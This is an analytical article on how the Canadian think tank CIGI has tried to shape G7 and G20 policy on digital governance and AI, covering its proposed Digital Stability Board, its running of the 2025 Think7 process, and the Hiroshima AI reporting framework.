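# The Centre for International Governance Innovation in G7, G20 and AI Summit Diplomacy

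## What CIGI is and how a think tank reaches the G7 and G20

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, that studies how countries make rules together, mostly for data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Jim Balsillie founded it in 2001, when he was co-chief executive of Research In Motion, the company behind the BlackBerry phone. CIGI directs much of its work at two informal groups of governments, the G7 and the G20. The G7 is made up of seven large advanced democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. The G20 is wider and includes 19 countries, among them China, India and Russia, as well as the European Union and the African Union.

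CIGI authors have proposed to the G20 a new body, the Digital Stability Board, to coordinate rules for the digital economy. CIGI also ran the official think-tank process of Canada's 2025 G7 presidency, and its Global AI Risks Initiative promotes an international agreement on the dangers of advanced AI. These activities are easier to establish than their effect on what governments did.

### Money, people and the turn to AI

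CIGI was originally called the New Economy Institute and took its present name in 2002. In a notice for the think tank's twentieth anniversary, the University of Waterloo put the founding gift at $30 million, including $10 million from Mike Lazaridis, Balsillie's co-chief executive. The federal government matched the gift a year later. The federal and Ontario governments also contributed $50 million to CIGI's $69 million campus. CIGI shares the campus with a graduate school of international affairs, and the city provided the land on a 99-year lease.

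CIGI's early research dealt with international relations and the world economy, and was unified by the idea that presidents and prime ministers should meet as the G20. The group had existed since the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Rohinton Medhora, CIGI's president from 2012 to 2022, recalled that the campaign for leaders' meetings gave CIGI its purpose and identity. His essay was reprinted in *CIGI Celebrates 20 Years of Research and Expert Analysis* (2021), published by CIGI's partner, the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). Leaders began meeting as the G20 in 2008. By 2021, Medhora thought the group had been drifting for years and that the next gap in world governance was in the rules and institutions for data and new technology. CIGI had by then moved its research to those subjects.

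The move came with a much smaller budget. In 2019 Ontario cancelled a ten-year, $30 million agreement that paid for CIGI's research on international law. *Waterloo think-tank lays off more than 20 employees* (Banger, 2019) reports that the money had made up about 20 per cent of CIGI's income the year before, and that 21 people lost their jobs. CIGI cut 11 more positions in January 2020. This second round was at least partly CIGI's choice, although people sometimes attribute it to the provincial cut as well. CTV Kitchener's *CIGI eliminating 11 positions as it refocuses its strategy* links it to a new five-year plan, under which CIGI reduced its annual budget from about $12 million to $8 million.

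CIGI has since grown again, and is mid-sized by world standards but large for Canada. The On Think Tanks directory entry, *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, lists 38 staff in 2023 and 50 in 2025, compared with a Canadian average of 21. It also shows publications rising from 29 in 2023 to 53 in 2024.

CIGI's strategic plan for 2025 to 2030 commits it to research in four areas: AI and other transformative technologies, the role of data in the economy and society, the implications of digitalization for security and democracy, and international cooperation and governance. CIGI wants this research to be "impactful" as well as innovative. *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, a profile by Research Impact Canada, a Canadian network for putting research to use, states the mission more bluntly. It says CIGI does its research and analysis "to influence policy", a goal that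 CIGI chose and can be judged by.

Paul Samson has been CIGI's president since September 2022. He came to the job after 24 years in the Canadian public service, including senior posts in the foreign and finance ministries, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Alumnus Paul Samson Named President of the Centre for International Governance Innovation* (2022). From 2015 to 2019 he co-chaired the G20's Framework Working Group, in which officials discuss the state of the world economy. He had also sat on CIGI's board. Queen's University's biography *Paul Samson* adds that he worked under three prime ministers in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

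### How a G7 or G20 year runs

The G7 and G20 have no treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. A different member takes the presidency of each group every year, and its civil servants propose the agenda, call the meetings, write first drafts and decide which guests to invite. Each leader appoints a personal negotiator, known as a sherpa.

Two former Canadian sherpas, Peter Boehm and Peter Harder, described a sherpa's job on a podcast that the Canadian Global Affairs Institute recorded on 9 June 2025, a week before G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Alberta. Boehm's team began preparing for the 2018 summit at Charlevoix in Quebec as soon as the Italian summit ended in 2017. They worked out what the prime minister would probably want, discussed it with him and then launched initiatives. The host never fully controls the agenda, because some business carries over from the previous summit and some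 comes from current events. Boehm gave the sovereign debt crisis and the war in Ukraine as examples.

The sherpas meet several times during the year. Ministers of finance, foreign affairs and other portfolios also meet, and usually issue a statement at the end. At home, each sherpa has to keep the whole government aligned, which can mean briefing the cabinet. Harder says the leaders' closing statement, the communiqué, "flows pretty logically from the priorities" of the host. The sherpas argue over its wording at their last meeting before the summit and often finish only the night before the leaders meet.

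Every member has to agree to the text, and negotiations can go badly. At Charlevoix the sherpas sat through two all-night sessions. The United States insisted on a separate paragraph on climate change, and the leaders themselves had to settle what to call the international order. Boehm has come to doubt that communiqués are worth the effort. For 2025 he expected short statements on single subjects instead, because a full consensus document would have meant "a race to the bottom". A short statement on one subject leaves a friendly official no spare paragraph in which to place an outsider's proposal.

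The G20 works in much the same way, with two differences. Because of the group's origins, finance ministries and central banks still hold their own series of meetings alongside the sherpas', so a proposal about financial rules and a proposal about AI may go to different officials. Consensus is also harder to reach because it must include the United States, China, Russia and India.

In both groups, negotiations end in a political promise that no court can enforce and no parliament has to ratify. Such a promise can still have lasting effects. For example, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries, and it has outlasted the crisis that prompted it.

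### Where outsiders get in

The most formal way for a think tank to reach the G7 or G20 is through an engagement group, a recognised body outside government that advises the presidency. Business, labour, women and civil society, among others, have such groups, and think tanks have Think7 (T7) at the G7 and Think20 (T20) at the G20. Researchers submit policy ideas, task forces select the best and edit them into short briefs, and the chairs condense the briefs into a communiqué, which governments have no duty to answer or agree with. CIGI's *T7 Canada Communiqué* (2025) describes how hundreds of submitted ideas became about 20 briefs, which served as background for the text the organisers would give to the presidency before the summit.

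Think tanks also reach the G7 and G20 in less visible ways. A presidency or ministry may invite specialists to an expert meeting while it is still forming its views. Officials also attend workshops, some organised by think tanks, where they hear arguments before their ministers have taken a position. These conversations are often off the record, which is useful to officials but makes ideas harder to trace later.

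Published commentary is open to more people but probably has less influence. *G7 Canada*, a volume of articles for the Kananaskis summit, includes pieces by the heads of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Labour Organization, by academics, and by the co-chairs of Women7, the engagement group on gender equality. Sherpas may read such a volume, but articles printed for a summit come out when most of the bargaining is over.

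A proposal's chances depend a good deal on when it arrives. While the host is choosing its priorities, it has themes to fill and may welcome a worked-out proposal. Once drafts are circulating, every other government must agree to the addition, and each sherpa has to clear it with the bureaucracy at home. In the last weeks, negotiators are mostly trying to remove disagreements, so a new idea would have to be either minor or very hard to refuse.

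The 2025 calendar was unusually tight. Justin Trudeau had resigned as prime minister, and Boehm thought he had not wanted to settle themes and guests for his successor. Mark Carney set out his priorities only a few days before the podcast, but the think tanks' communiqué is dated May, so the think tanks had to write it for an agenda he had not yet announced. A proposal that misses one summit may still be taken up at a later one, since the next host inherits unfinished business and starts planning a year ahead.

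### Four levels of evidence for influence

Think tanks have every reason to claim influence, and governments seldom say where they got an idea. It helps to sort the evidence by how much it can prove, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Participation: CIGI took part. Its people ran a process, spoke at a meeting or submitted a brief.
2. Reception: officials received the idea or discussed it.
3. Match: an official text contains something that corresponds to the idea.
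4. Credit: a document, or somebody who took part in the decision, names CIGI as a source.

A match is the most tempting of these to over-read, because the idea may have travelled from the government to the think tank. Suppose a think tank publishes a brief in March urging the G7 to create a shared register of damage to undersea cables, and the leaders announce one in June. Suppose also that two ministries had been circulating a plan for a register since a ship cut a cable the previous autumn, and that the brief's author had heard about it from an official at a workshop. The leaders would then have announced the register even if nobody had written the brief, but someone who had only the brief and the announcement could not know that.

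Telling them apart would require more evidence, such as a government draft from before March, an unusual detail that appeared only in the brief before the announcement, or an official's recollection. If hundreds of ideas go into an engagement group, a few will resemble whatever the leaders adopt, and more than a few will if their authors wrote about things governments were already considering.

Credit can mislead too. Hosts thank their helpers out of politeness, and a think tank's annual report is not a neutral source on its own work, so it matters who gives the credit and how specific it is. A lack of credit proves little, because summit texts do not usually cite outside contributors.

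The leaders' G20 can be tested this way, and Medhora, CIGI's former president, has already done so. CIGI had worked on the idea for years and promoted it among policy makers, and in 2008 governments did what it had recommended. That amounts to participation, a plausible claim of reception and an excellent match. Yet Medhora wrote in the essay that INET reprinted that anyone would be "hard pressed" to credit the result to CIGI or to the others who had taken up the idea. The financial crisis made leaders act. He did claim that researchers had already worked through the questions of structure, scope and operation, so the change felt less abrupt when it came. The introduction above his essay is a little bolder, crediting CIGI with a role in "laying the groundwork". Medhora's more careful version describes a modest influence, having a plan ready when events create the demand for one, which is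 easy to believe in but very hard to measure.

### Access and independence

Samson's career helps with this kind of work. A former co-chair of a G20 working group knows which official is drafting a given paragraph and when suggestions are still welcome. Officials will probably also return his calls. His predecessors had similar advantages. CIGI's first executive director, John English, had been a member of Parliament, and Thomas Bernes, who ran the centre before Medhora, had held senior posts in the Canadian government, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

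The same background raises doubt about how independent CIGI is of the governments it advises. People who have spent decades in a ministry tend to know what it will accept, and may stop proposing what it won't. CIGI's funding adds to the doubt. It calls itself "an independent, non-partisan think tank" and, in the same description, acknowledges support from the Government of Canada, the Government of Ontario and Balsillie. CIGI says on its *Publications* page that its papers, briefs and reports have been through a review process. Such a review can catch weak arguments but has less effect on the choice of subject, where a funder's preferences would be more likely to show.

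Donors have less leverage through gifts they have already made than through grants that come up for renewal. CIGI reported $175 million in assets in mid-2019, and a budget of $8 million is less than 5 per cent of that, although some of the assets are presumably property. Government funding can still be withdrawn, and 21 people lost their jobs when Ontario changed its policy. The cut does not appear to have been a punishment for anything CIGI had written. SPON's *Mowat Centre to shut down after losing government funding*, about another Ontario think tank, quotes a provincial spokesperson as saying that the government had "cancelled funding to all think tanks".

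Private money deserves the same scrutiny, because CIGI's founder, Jim Balsillie, has declared interests in the field that CIGI studies. Balsillie, who still chaired CIGI's board in 2021, also chairs the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies. He gave $10 million to start a separate think tank under that group to influence Canada's economic and defence policy, according to The Logic's *Tech lobby group launches think tank with $10M from Jim Balsillie*. This is not evidence that he steers CIGI's research.

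These connections matter more for judging CIGI's influence than for judging its proposals, since a reader can assess an argument for a new institution without knowing who paid for it. Praise from a Canadian official is weaker evidence of influence than the same praise from a Japanese or Italian official, because the Canadian government has helped to fund CIGI and once employed its president.

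## Proposing a new digital regulator to the G20

A CIGI researcher proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019, and two years later the Think20 asked the G20 to create it. G20 leaders did not, and they have since taken a different approach to AI.

By then CIGI had moved on from campaigning for leaders' meetings and was writing for the G20 about technology. In 2017 Julie Maupin, a CIGI senior fellow, wrote a paper for the G20 on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin. She raised the idea of a consortium of central banks to study national currencies built on blockchain, according to Cryptonewz's *G20 Should Create Central Bank Blockchain Consortium, Report Says* (2017). In 2021 Susan Aaronson and colleagues wrote a Think20 brief on "data free flow with trust", Japan's slogan for letting data cross borders under agreed protections. Global Solutions Initiative's *TF4* (2021),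 a list of that year's digital briefs, gives Aaronson's affiliation as George Washington University, but she also belongs to CIGI, so it isn't clear whether the brief was CIGI's. The Digital Stability Board brief of the same year clearly was, since both its authors worked there.

### From a slogan to a design

People at CIGI were discussing a grand bargain for the digital economy before anyone had designed a board. Metaviews' *The Future of Global Governance* (2018) describes Jim Balsillie, CIGI's founder, calling for a second "Bretton Woods moment". The Allies agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. Balsillie thought existing institutions could not cope with the digital economy and the world needed new ones.

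Robert Fay supplied the design in 2019. He led CIGI's research on the digital economy and had held senior posts at the Bank of Canada, which may be why he modelled the regulator on financial regulation. He set out the idea in an essay for a CIGI series on platforms, and the Irish Times adapted the essay as *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*. Fay suggested starting with the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a group of 11 countries that had a little over 400 million people in total and did not include China or India. Other countries could join when they wished.

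Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president, and Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, made the broader case in April 2020 in Project Syndicate's *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods*, which urged world leaders to continue the work of the 1944 negotiators. The pandemic had led governments to do things that had recently seemed unthinkable, and McGill University's *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods* (2020) summarises their message as a call to start planning for what came next.

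*A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (Fay and Medhora, 2021), a brief for the Think20 during Italy's G20 presidency, combined the two lines of work and proposed that the G20 itself found the board. This was a substantial change from the 2019 plan. The G20 had created a similar institution before and could give a new one real standing. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China could now each block the board, which Fay had once proposed to start without China.

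### What the board would have done

At the top of the board would be a plenary, a meeting of the full membership held at least once a year. It would set objectives, oversee the work and decide what results to aim for. Working groups would bring together governments, regulators, standard-setting bodies, civil society and the platforms themselves, and would report to the plenary and ultimately to the G20. Fay and Medhora gave the board five functions:

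1. Coordinate rules on subjects such as privacy, data quality, accountability for algorithms, disinformation, competition and the integrity of elections.
2. Monitor whether countries put the rules into practice, partly through reviews that the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD already carry out. Platforms would undergo peer review too.
3. Assess risks in the digital economy, including the side effects of new regulation.
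4. Test new forms of regulation, for example in "sandboxes", where a regulator lets firms try something out under supervision.
5. Feed the results to other organisations and to countries with few experts of their own.

The board might also publish an annual report on digital risks and opportunities, like those of the IMF. The board would not have been a regulator in the ordinary sense, because it could not fine companies or pass laws. Countries would keep their own rules, and the proposal left room for differences in "values and cultures".

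The new regulator's first job would be to coordinate technical standards. Many organisations already write them for AI and data, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, but nobody coordinates the work. Fay and Medhora proposed a Digital Standards Working Group to do so. Standards are a sensible place to start because they take less time to produce than laws, and laws often incorporate them. If the group agreed on a common format for moving a person's contacts and photographs from one social network to another, a country could pass a law requiring platforms to use it, without having to invent its own. A company could then build a single export tool for every country with such a law.

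### The argument from the banks

Fay and Medhora base their case on the history of the Financial Stability Board. In the 1990s and 2000s, banks and insurers grew into huge global companies under light regulation. Governments trusted that self-interest and concern for reputation would restrain them. The Financial Stability Forum, an international body that Fay and Medhora call a "talk shop", assessed the risks, but it had few members and no country had to act on its advice.

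After the financial crisis, the G20 turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board in 2009, giving it a broader mandate, a steering committee, a full-time secretary general and a larger staff in Basel. Although it had no treaty basis, the new board steered a vast programme of reform past powerful opponents. Andrew Bailey, its chair, maintains in *Strengthening global financial resilience* that the reforms have since proved their worth, though he is assessing his own organisation (Bailey, 2025). On this argument, platforms now resemble the banks of 2005 because they are huge, global and opaque and largely write their own rules, so the G20 should do for them what it did for banks, preferably before a crisis occurs.

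The description of platforms is fair, but the Financial Stability Board had advantages that a digital board would lack. The first was the crisis. In 2008 banks were failing in several countries at once and governments were paying to rescue them, so finance ministers who disagreed about much else badly wanted the same thing. Fay and Medhora offer the pandemic as the digital equivalent, but they also point out that platforms kept people working, shopping and studying through it, so it was not a failure of platforms. The harms they list, such as disinformation, surveillance and monopoly power, mostly build up slowly, and some governments carry out the surveillance themselves.

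The Financial Stability Board's members also came from central banks, finance ministries and regulators that already had legal power over banks, so they could impose at home what they agreed in Basel. Power over platforms is scattered among privacy commissioners, competition authorities, telecoms regulators and election officials, and in many countries nobody has it. Fay and Medhora want a board because the existing arrangements are "incoherent and fragmented", but that fragmentation is also a reason to expect that the board's members would have had trouble carrying out what they agreed.

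This matters most for assessing risks, which would require access to the platforms' data and algorithms. The proposal acknowledges that platforms would probably strongly resist giving this access, but argues that regulators already demand the same kind of access from banks and drug companies. That seems right in principle. In practice, a bank opens its books because a national law obliges it to and because it can lose its licence. The board would have had no such powers of its own, so each country would first have had to pass a law giving somebody the power to inspect the platforms' data and algorithms.

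Agreement among the largest economies is harder still. Fay and Medhora divide the digital world into three spheres. The United States uses its trade agreements to protect open data flows, which send data to American firms, and it gives platforms legal protection for what users post. The European Union regulates in the name of privacy and individual rights. China keeps data within its borders and wants to spread its technology and values by setting standards. Most people live outside all three spheres and have little say in any of them.

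The proposed solution is common standards with national variation. This could work well for file formats, but it works less well when governments disagree about whether data should leave the country at all, because allowing variation leaves that disagreement unresolved. The problem has persisted since 2021. In *Multilateral Governance for the Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence*, Armstrong and Taylor still see a risk of three blocs forming around the United States, China and the European Union. They favour shared principles, regional forums and publicly guaranteed systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange, with middle powers such as Japan and Australia helping the larger powers to talk.

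Fay and Medhora justify a new institution by arguing that the IMF and the World Bank are busy and that no existing body covers the whole range of digital issues. If each body reforms only its own area, they argue, the result will be as piecemeal as before. They add that founding a new institution would show that governments took the subject seriously.

CIGI's *Diagnosing the international governance issues created by the data-driven economy* records a discussion among 20 experts, 13 of them affiliated with CIGI. They broadly agreed that current arrangements were unfit for purpose but split over whether to update existing institutions or create new ones, and some doubted that new ones could be created. The note nevertheless recommends the board as a home for many of the other proposals. Twenty governments were unlikely to be easier to persuade than a group with so many CIGI members.

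### What the G20 did in 2021

The proposal won support from other think tanks. T20 Italy's *Final Communiqué* (2021), which the Think20 issued in early October, recommends that the G20 "establish a Digital Stability Board" and describes it much as Fay and Medhora had. The trade section of the same document proposes a separate "Sustainable Technology Board", also modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The communiqué does not explain how the two boards would fit together.

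G20 leaders met in Rome at the end of that month. The G20's Rome declaration of 31 October 2021 has a good deal about digital policy but no new board:

| What the CIGI brief asked for | What the leaders agreed |
|---|---|
| A new board reporting to the G20 | An existing task force on the digital economy becomes a working group |
| Coordinated rules for data and AI | More work on the G20's 2019 AI Principles, and a search for common ground between national data rules |
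| Reviews of countries and platforms | No equivalent |
| Access to platforms' data and algorithms | No equivalent, though the leaders promised work on internet safety in 2022 |
| Standard setting as the first task | Support for using agreed international standards to help businesses go digital |

The working group is the closest match, since it too was an upgrade of an existing G20 body. It is still a poor match, because a working group is a regular meeting of officials, without the staff or outside members that Fay and Medhora wanted. The timing doesn't fit either, since the G20's digital ministers agreed on its terms of reference on 5 August 2021, a month before the date on the CIGI brief. Fay's essay had been public since 2019, so some earlier influence is conceivable, but no document shows it. Italy's minister for technological innovation, Vittorio Colao, called the group the main achievement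 of the talks and credited Italy's presidency, according to India TV's *G20 ministers agree on digital working group, discuss cybersecurity* (2021).

In the same declaration, the leaders set up a small task force of finance and health officials to prepare for pandemics, so they were not against new bodies in general. They created it in response to the COVID-19 crisis, which fits the view that the digital board had no comparable crisis to prompt its creation.

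In an outside assessment, *T20 2021 Recommendations Realized at the G20 Rome Summit*, Brittaney Warren (2022) of the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto compared all 220 Think20 recommendations with the leaders' 225 commitments. Warren also scored the Digital Stability Board as no match, though the assessment listed three loosely related commitments on cybersecurity, AI and data protection. Across all the recommendations, 18 matched fully and 58 partly, or 35 per cent together, compared with 11 per cent in 2020 and 46 per cent in 2019.

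Warren interprets these numbers inconsistently. In her summary, she tells think tanks that taking part "appears to have some influence", but in her conclusion she finds "little evidence" that the Think20 influences the summit. The conclusion is safer, because a count of matches cannot show who had an idea first. The failure of the board is easier to interpret, because the board was a specific request, made by name in an official channel, and the leaders did something much smaller.

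### South Africa, the United States and the fate of the board

Fay raised the proposal again before India's 2023 G20 presidency. In an interview with Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy institute, he said that India could use the presidency to champion the board and speak for countries outside the three data spheres.

By 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the G20 had a task force on AI, but it was not moving towards a global regulator. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) is a chair's statement, which is weaker than a declaration approved by every member. It accepts the need for global cooperation and affirms that jurisdictions "are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI". Its practical measures concern access to computing power, data and training, especially in Africa, through a voluntary partnership with the African Union.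 A new service to help countries write AI policy went to UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, although Fay and Medhora had argued against giving new tasks to existing bodies. The statement thanks the Think20, along with other engagement groups, but does not link any measure to a think tank.

The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has worsened the board's prospects. President Donald Trump boycotted South Africa's summit, partly out of what the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls a "deep aversion to multilateral institutions". His administration then narrowed the G20's agenda to economic growth. Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* lists removing regulatory burdens as the first of three themes, which leaves little room for a body meant to coordinate regulation. The other two are energy and innovative technologies,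 and LatestLY's *US Holds First G20 Sherpa Meeting Without South Africa* reports a working group for each theme, plus one on trade. AI fits most naturally under innovative technologies, as something to promote.

A consortium of American think tanks is continuing the Think20 this year through what Brookings' *Informal T20* describes as an informal process. The schedule the Stimson Center (2026) published in May put the Think20 summit in New York on 18 and 19 November and the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Only one sherpa meeting would fall between the two, so recommendations first made in New York would reach negotiators very late.

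In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board consulted on 12 sound practices for banks and other financial institutions that use AI, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). The practices cover how firms govern AI and manage its risks from development to use. This is the sector-by-sector approach that the Digital Stability Board was supposed to replace, and it has the advantage that financial supervisors already exist to apply it.

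CIGI no longer seems to be pushing the board, although it is not known to have renounced the idea. Medhora and Fay, who wrote the 2021 brief, have both left the jobs they held then. Medhora's presidency ended in 2022, and Fay ran the digital economy programme until February 2024, according to the credits of CIGI and Oliver Wyman's *The New Monetary Order* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *Bob Fay* now lists him as a CIGI senior fellow. Fay's successor chaired the digital task force of the 2025 Think7, and Think7's *Task Force 2* includes data flows and digital money among its topics, but not a new board.

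As a more modest approach, CIGI also runs a network in which digital regulators, civil servants and legislative staff discuss new rules for online platforms. CIGI's *Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms* suggests that the network could "easily develop into an ongoing institution" for sharing best practices, including standards for the reports that platforms publish about themselves. Such a network has no mandate from leaders, but it can start with whichever regulators want to join, without the G20's consent.

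## Running the think-tank process of Canada's 2025 G7 presidency

CIGI had a more official role at the G7. It ran Think7 during Canada's 2025 presidency and delivered the group's recommendations to the Canadian government shortly before the summit. Six weeks later, G7 leaders published statements on AI and quantum technology, and their ministers followed with a declaration in December.

### From abstracts to a communiqué

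CIGI began collecting ideas before the presidency started. According to Think7's *Abstract Submission*, authors had until 31 December 2024 to send in up to 300 words on a global problem and what G7 countries should do about it. They would hear three weeks later whether to write a full brief, which would then go through internal peer review. The task forces must have turned down most of the hundreds of ideas that came in, since only 20 became briefs. The annex to CIGI's communiqué lists five on AI and quantum technology, six on the digital economy, five on the environment, energy and development, and four on peace and security.

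On 1 and 2 April 2025, CIGI hosted a Think7 summit on its Waterloo campus. Anyone could follow it online, but only invited guests, including diplomats and government delegates, could attend in person (Think7, 2025). The task forces presented their draft recommendations there, a month before publication. Speakers included representatives of Italy's 2024 Think7, France's 2026 Think7 and South Africa's Think20, according to an account by IDOS, a German development institute that took part (*Think 7 Summit Canada 2025*, 2025).

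Outside Think7, CIGI also co-hosted a forum on 23 April with Canada's foreign ministry and the Council of Canadian Innovators, the lobby group that CIGI's founder chairs. The Digital Governance Council's *Shaping the Future of Technology Governance in the G7* (2025) records participants' complaints that Canada was good at AI research but slow to put AI to use in business. Those complaints are closer to what G7 leaders adopted in June than anything Think7 recommended on AI. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, though, because the government co-hosted the forum and may already have held the same view.

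CIGI published the communiqué on 5 May. The leaders met at Kananaskis from 15 to 17 June, and the ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December.

### What the convenor controlled

Paul Samson, CIGI's president, convened Think7, and people affiliated with CIGI chaired three of the four task forces. Tracey Forrest chaired the task force on AI and quantum technology, S. Yash Kalash the one on the digital economy, and Raquel Garbers, a visiting executive at CIGI, the one on peace and security. Patricia Fuller of the International Institute for Sustainable Development chaired the fourth.

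The chairs and co-chairs had real power over content, because each idea needed their approval as an abstract, as a brief and as a line in the communiqué. For example, in *Enabling Quantum Technology Cooperation*, Dekker, Lambert and Martin-Bariteau (2025) asked the G7 to create a contact group on quantum technology. They also asked governments to adopt a risk-based regulatory framework, since export controls differed between members. The communiqué included the contact group but not the framework.

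CIGI had only partial control over the programme, however. Sixteen co-chairs came from other organisations, including Chatham House, the Atlantic Council and the UN's disarmament research institute, and the task forces depended on outside submissions. CIGI also held the role for only a year, before it passed to two European think tanks for France's 2026 presidency: the European Council on Foreign Relations and IDDRI, whose director had co-chaired one of the Canadian task forces. They too select the participants and write the communiqué, and they planned to brief officials in G7 capitals as well.

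The main limit of the Think7 process was that governments could ignore its results. Think7 is one of seven official engagement groups, and not always the first that people think of. In *G7 France*, Marconi (2026) urged the G7 to work with its engagement groups on AI and quantum technology, and singled out the groups for business and for technology companies.

### Three recommendations and a warning

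The AI and quantum task force made three recommendations, all of them for ways to share information.

The first was a shared G7 knowledge base on AI markets for competition authorities to use. Authorities already watch for mergers, but a company can also gain market power by renting out scarce computing capacity, signing exclusive distribution deals or hiring away a rival's researchers. The task force thought that ordinary reporting missed much of this and that no single authority could follow it all.

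The second was the contact group on quantum supply chains. Quantum computers, sensors and communication devices depend on specialised parts from a few suppliers. Governments had signed a growing number of bilateral agreements on quantum technology and learned something about those supplies from each, but the results were hard to compare. The group would map the dependencies and agree on common benchmarks. The task force modelled it on the G7's existing group for semiconductors.

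The third was an observatory for quantum-safe encryption. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and government files relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time and that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but a spy can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them later if one is built. The observatory would have tracked how quickly each country was switching to new encryption methods that should resist quantum computers. It might later have led to a voluntary code of conduct.

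None of the three deals with the safety of advanced AI, even though the preamble to the same communiqué raises it. The chairs warn there that automating AI research could bring "exponential gains in AI cognitive capabilities" and "new global-scale risks", and that managing these would take new forms of international cooperation, but they do not propose any. The closest recommendation elsewhere in the document is the peace and security task force's recommendation on autonomous weapons, which concerns how armies use AI.

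The most likely explanation is a lack of relevant briefs. Only one of the five briefs on AI and quantum technology called for an international agreement on AI. *International AI Governance Framework* (Khasru, Gillwald and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the G7 and G20 build a framework together, but it focused on bias, misinformation, cyber threats and weapons, and its proposal did not become a recommendation either. The chairs had no brief on automated AI research, though they could have asked for one, since CIGI employs people who work on this subject in its Global AI Risks Initiative.

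### The Hiroshima code and a plan to strengthen it

Two of those people made a proposal of their own, outside Think7, which built on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Japan started the process during its 2023 presidency, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code sets out 11 actions on matters such as managing risks, sharing information and keeping systems secure. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 governments asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to the UK Government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting Reporting Framework in February 2025.

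A company that takes part fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as how it identifies risks, protects its systems and marks AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD does not certify them, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts 25 by 4 May 2026. Growth has been slow, although later that month G7 ministers wrote of "significantly broader private sector engagement".

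The proposal came from Matthew da Mota and Christo Hall of CIGI and Emily Osborne of the Canadian SHIELD Institute. A company can give false answers, or truthfully describe poor safety practices, and still appear under the Hiroshima brand, as da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, observed. They suggested two remedies:

- **Mandatory reporting.** The G7 would encourage countries to require reports from AI developers and deployers, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A country could also write its own questionnaire, as long as it fitted with the OECD's.
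- **A review council.** Experts from inside and outside government would assess the reports, publish the best practices they found, and recommend changes to companies, to the questionnaire and to national policy.

The remedies suit the problem, and making reports a condition of public contracts would be fairly easy, because a government can often change its purchasing rules without a new law. But the remedies could weaken the framework's support among governments and companies, especially American ones, which da Mota and colleagues also value. Some of that support surely exists because the framework is voluntary and nobody grades the answers.

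The article was also poorly timed, coming out on 13 June, two days before the summit. The Montréal meeting in December was a fairer test.

### What governments adopted

The table compares the five proposals with the G7 leaders' Kananaskis statements on AI and on quantum technology, and with the G7's Montréal declaration (2025).

| Proposal | Kananaskis, June 2025 | Montréal, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
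| Think7: shared knowledge base on AI markets | No equivalent | Ministers welcome an updated compendium of ways to improve competition in digital markets |
| Think7: contact group on quantum supply chains | A joint working group on quantum technologies, with other tasks; a separate promise to secure supply chains | The working group starts as a pilot; a contact group continues for semiconductors only |
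| Think7: observatory for quantum-safe encryption | A promise to promote "timely adoption" of quantum-resilient security | No equivalent |
| CIGI researchers and co-author: mandatory reporting | A promise to raise awareness of the Reporting Framework | Support for the framework as a voluntary measure |
| CIGI researchers and co-author: council to review reports | No equivalent | The OECD should explore guidance to help readers understand the reports |

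The compendium on competition only loosely matches the task force's proposal. It collects approaches to regulating digital markets, whereas the task force wanted authorities to pool what they knew about the AI market itself. France came closer a year later, when digital ministers in the G7's Paris declaration (2026) welcomed a coming competition summit on what AI companies need, including computing power, data and talent. The task force had also listed computing power and talent. But the ministers presented the summit as part of existing discussions among competition authorities, and the task force itself had written of following up an earlier competition summit.

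Governments did a good deal about quantum-safe encryption without creating an observatory. Canada led the G7's cybersecurity agencies in negotiating a statement on the subject during its presidency, according to a notice from the French agency ANSSI, *G7 Cybersecurity Working Group Statement on preparing for a post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote the statement for technical managers in medium-sized and large organisations. The group advises them to list where they use vulnerable encryption, budget for replacing it and talk to their suppliers early, and it expects private companies to finish during the 2030s. In September 2026 the agencies issued a more urgent appeal to decision-makers, which ANSSI announced in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026). All of this is advice to organisations. Governments have less reason to want the observatory,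 which would have made their own progress public.

On AI reporting, the G7 has preferred wider participation to closer scrutiny. Reporting remains voluntary, and in 2026 the OECD simplified the questionnaire, partly to attract small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). The OECD also analyses the reports periodically, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for the next round. This periodic analysis covers a little of what the council would have done, but no outside body assesses individual companies.

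### Where the quantum working group came from

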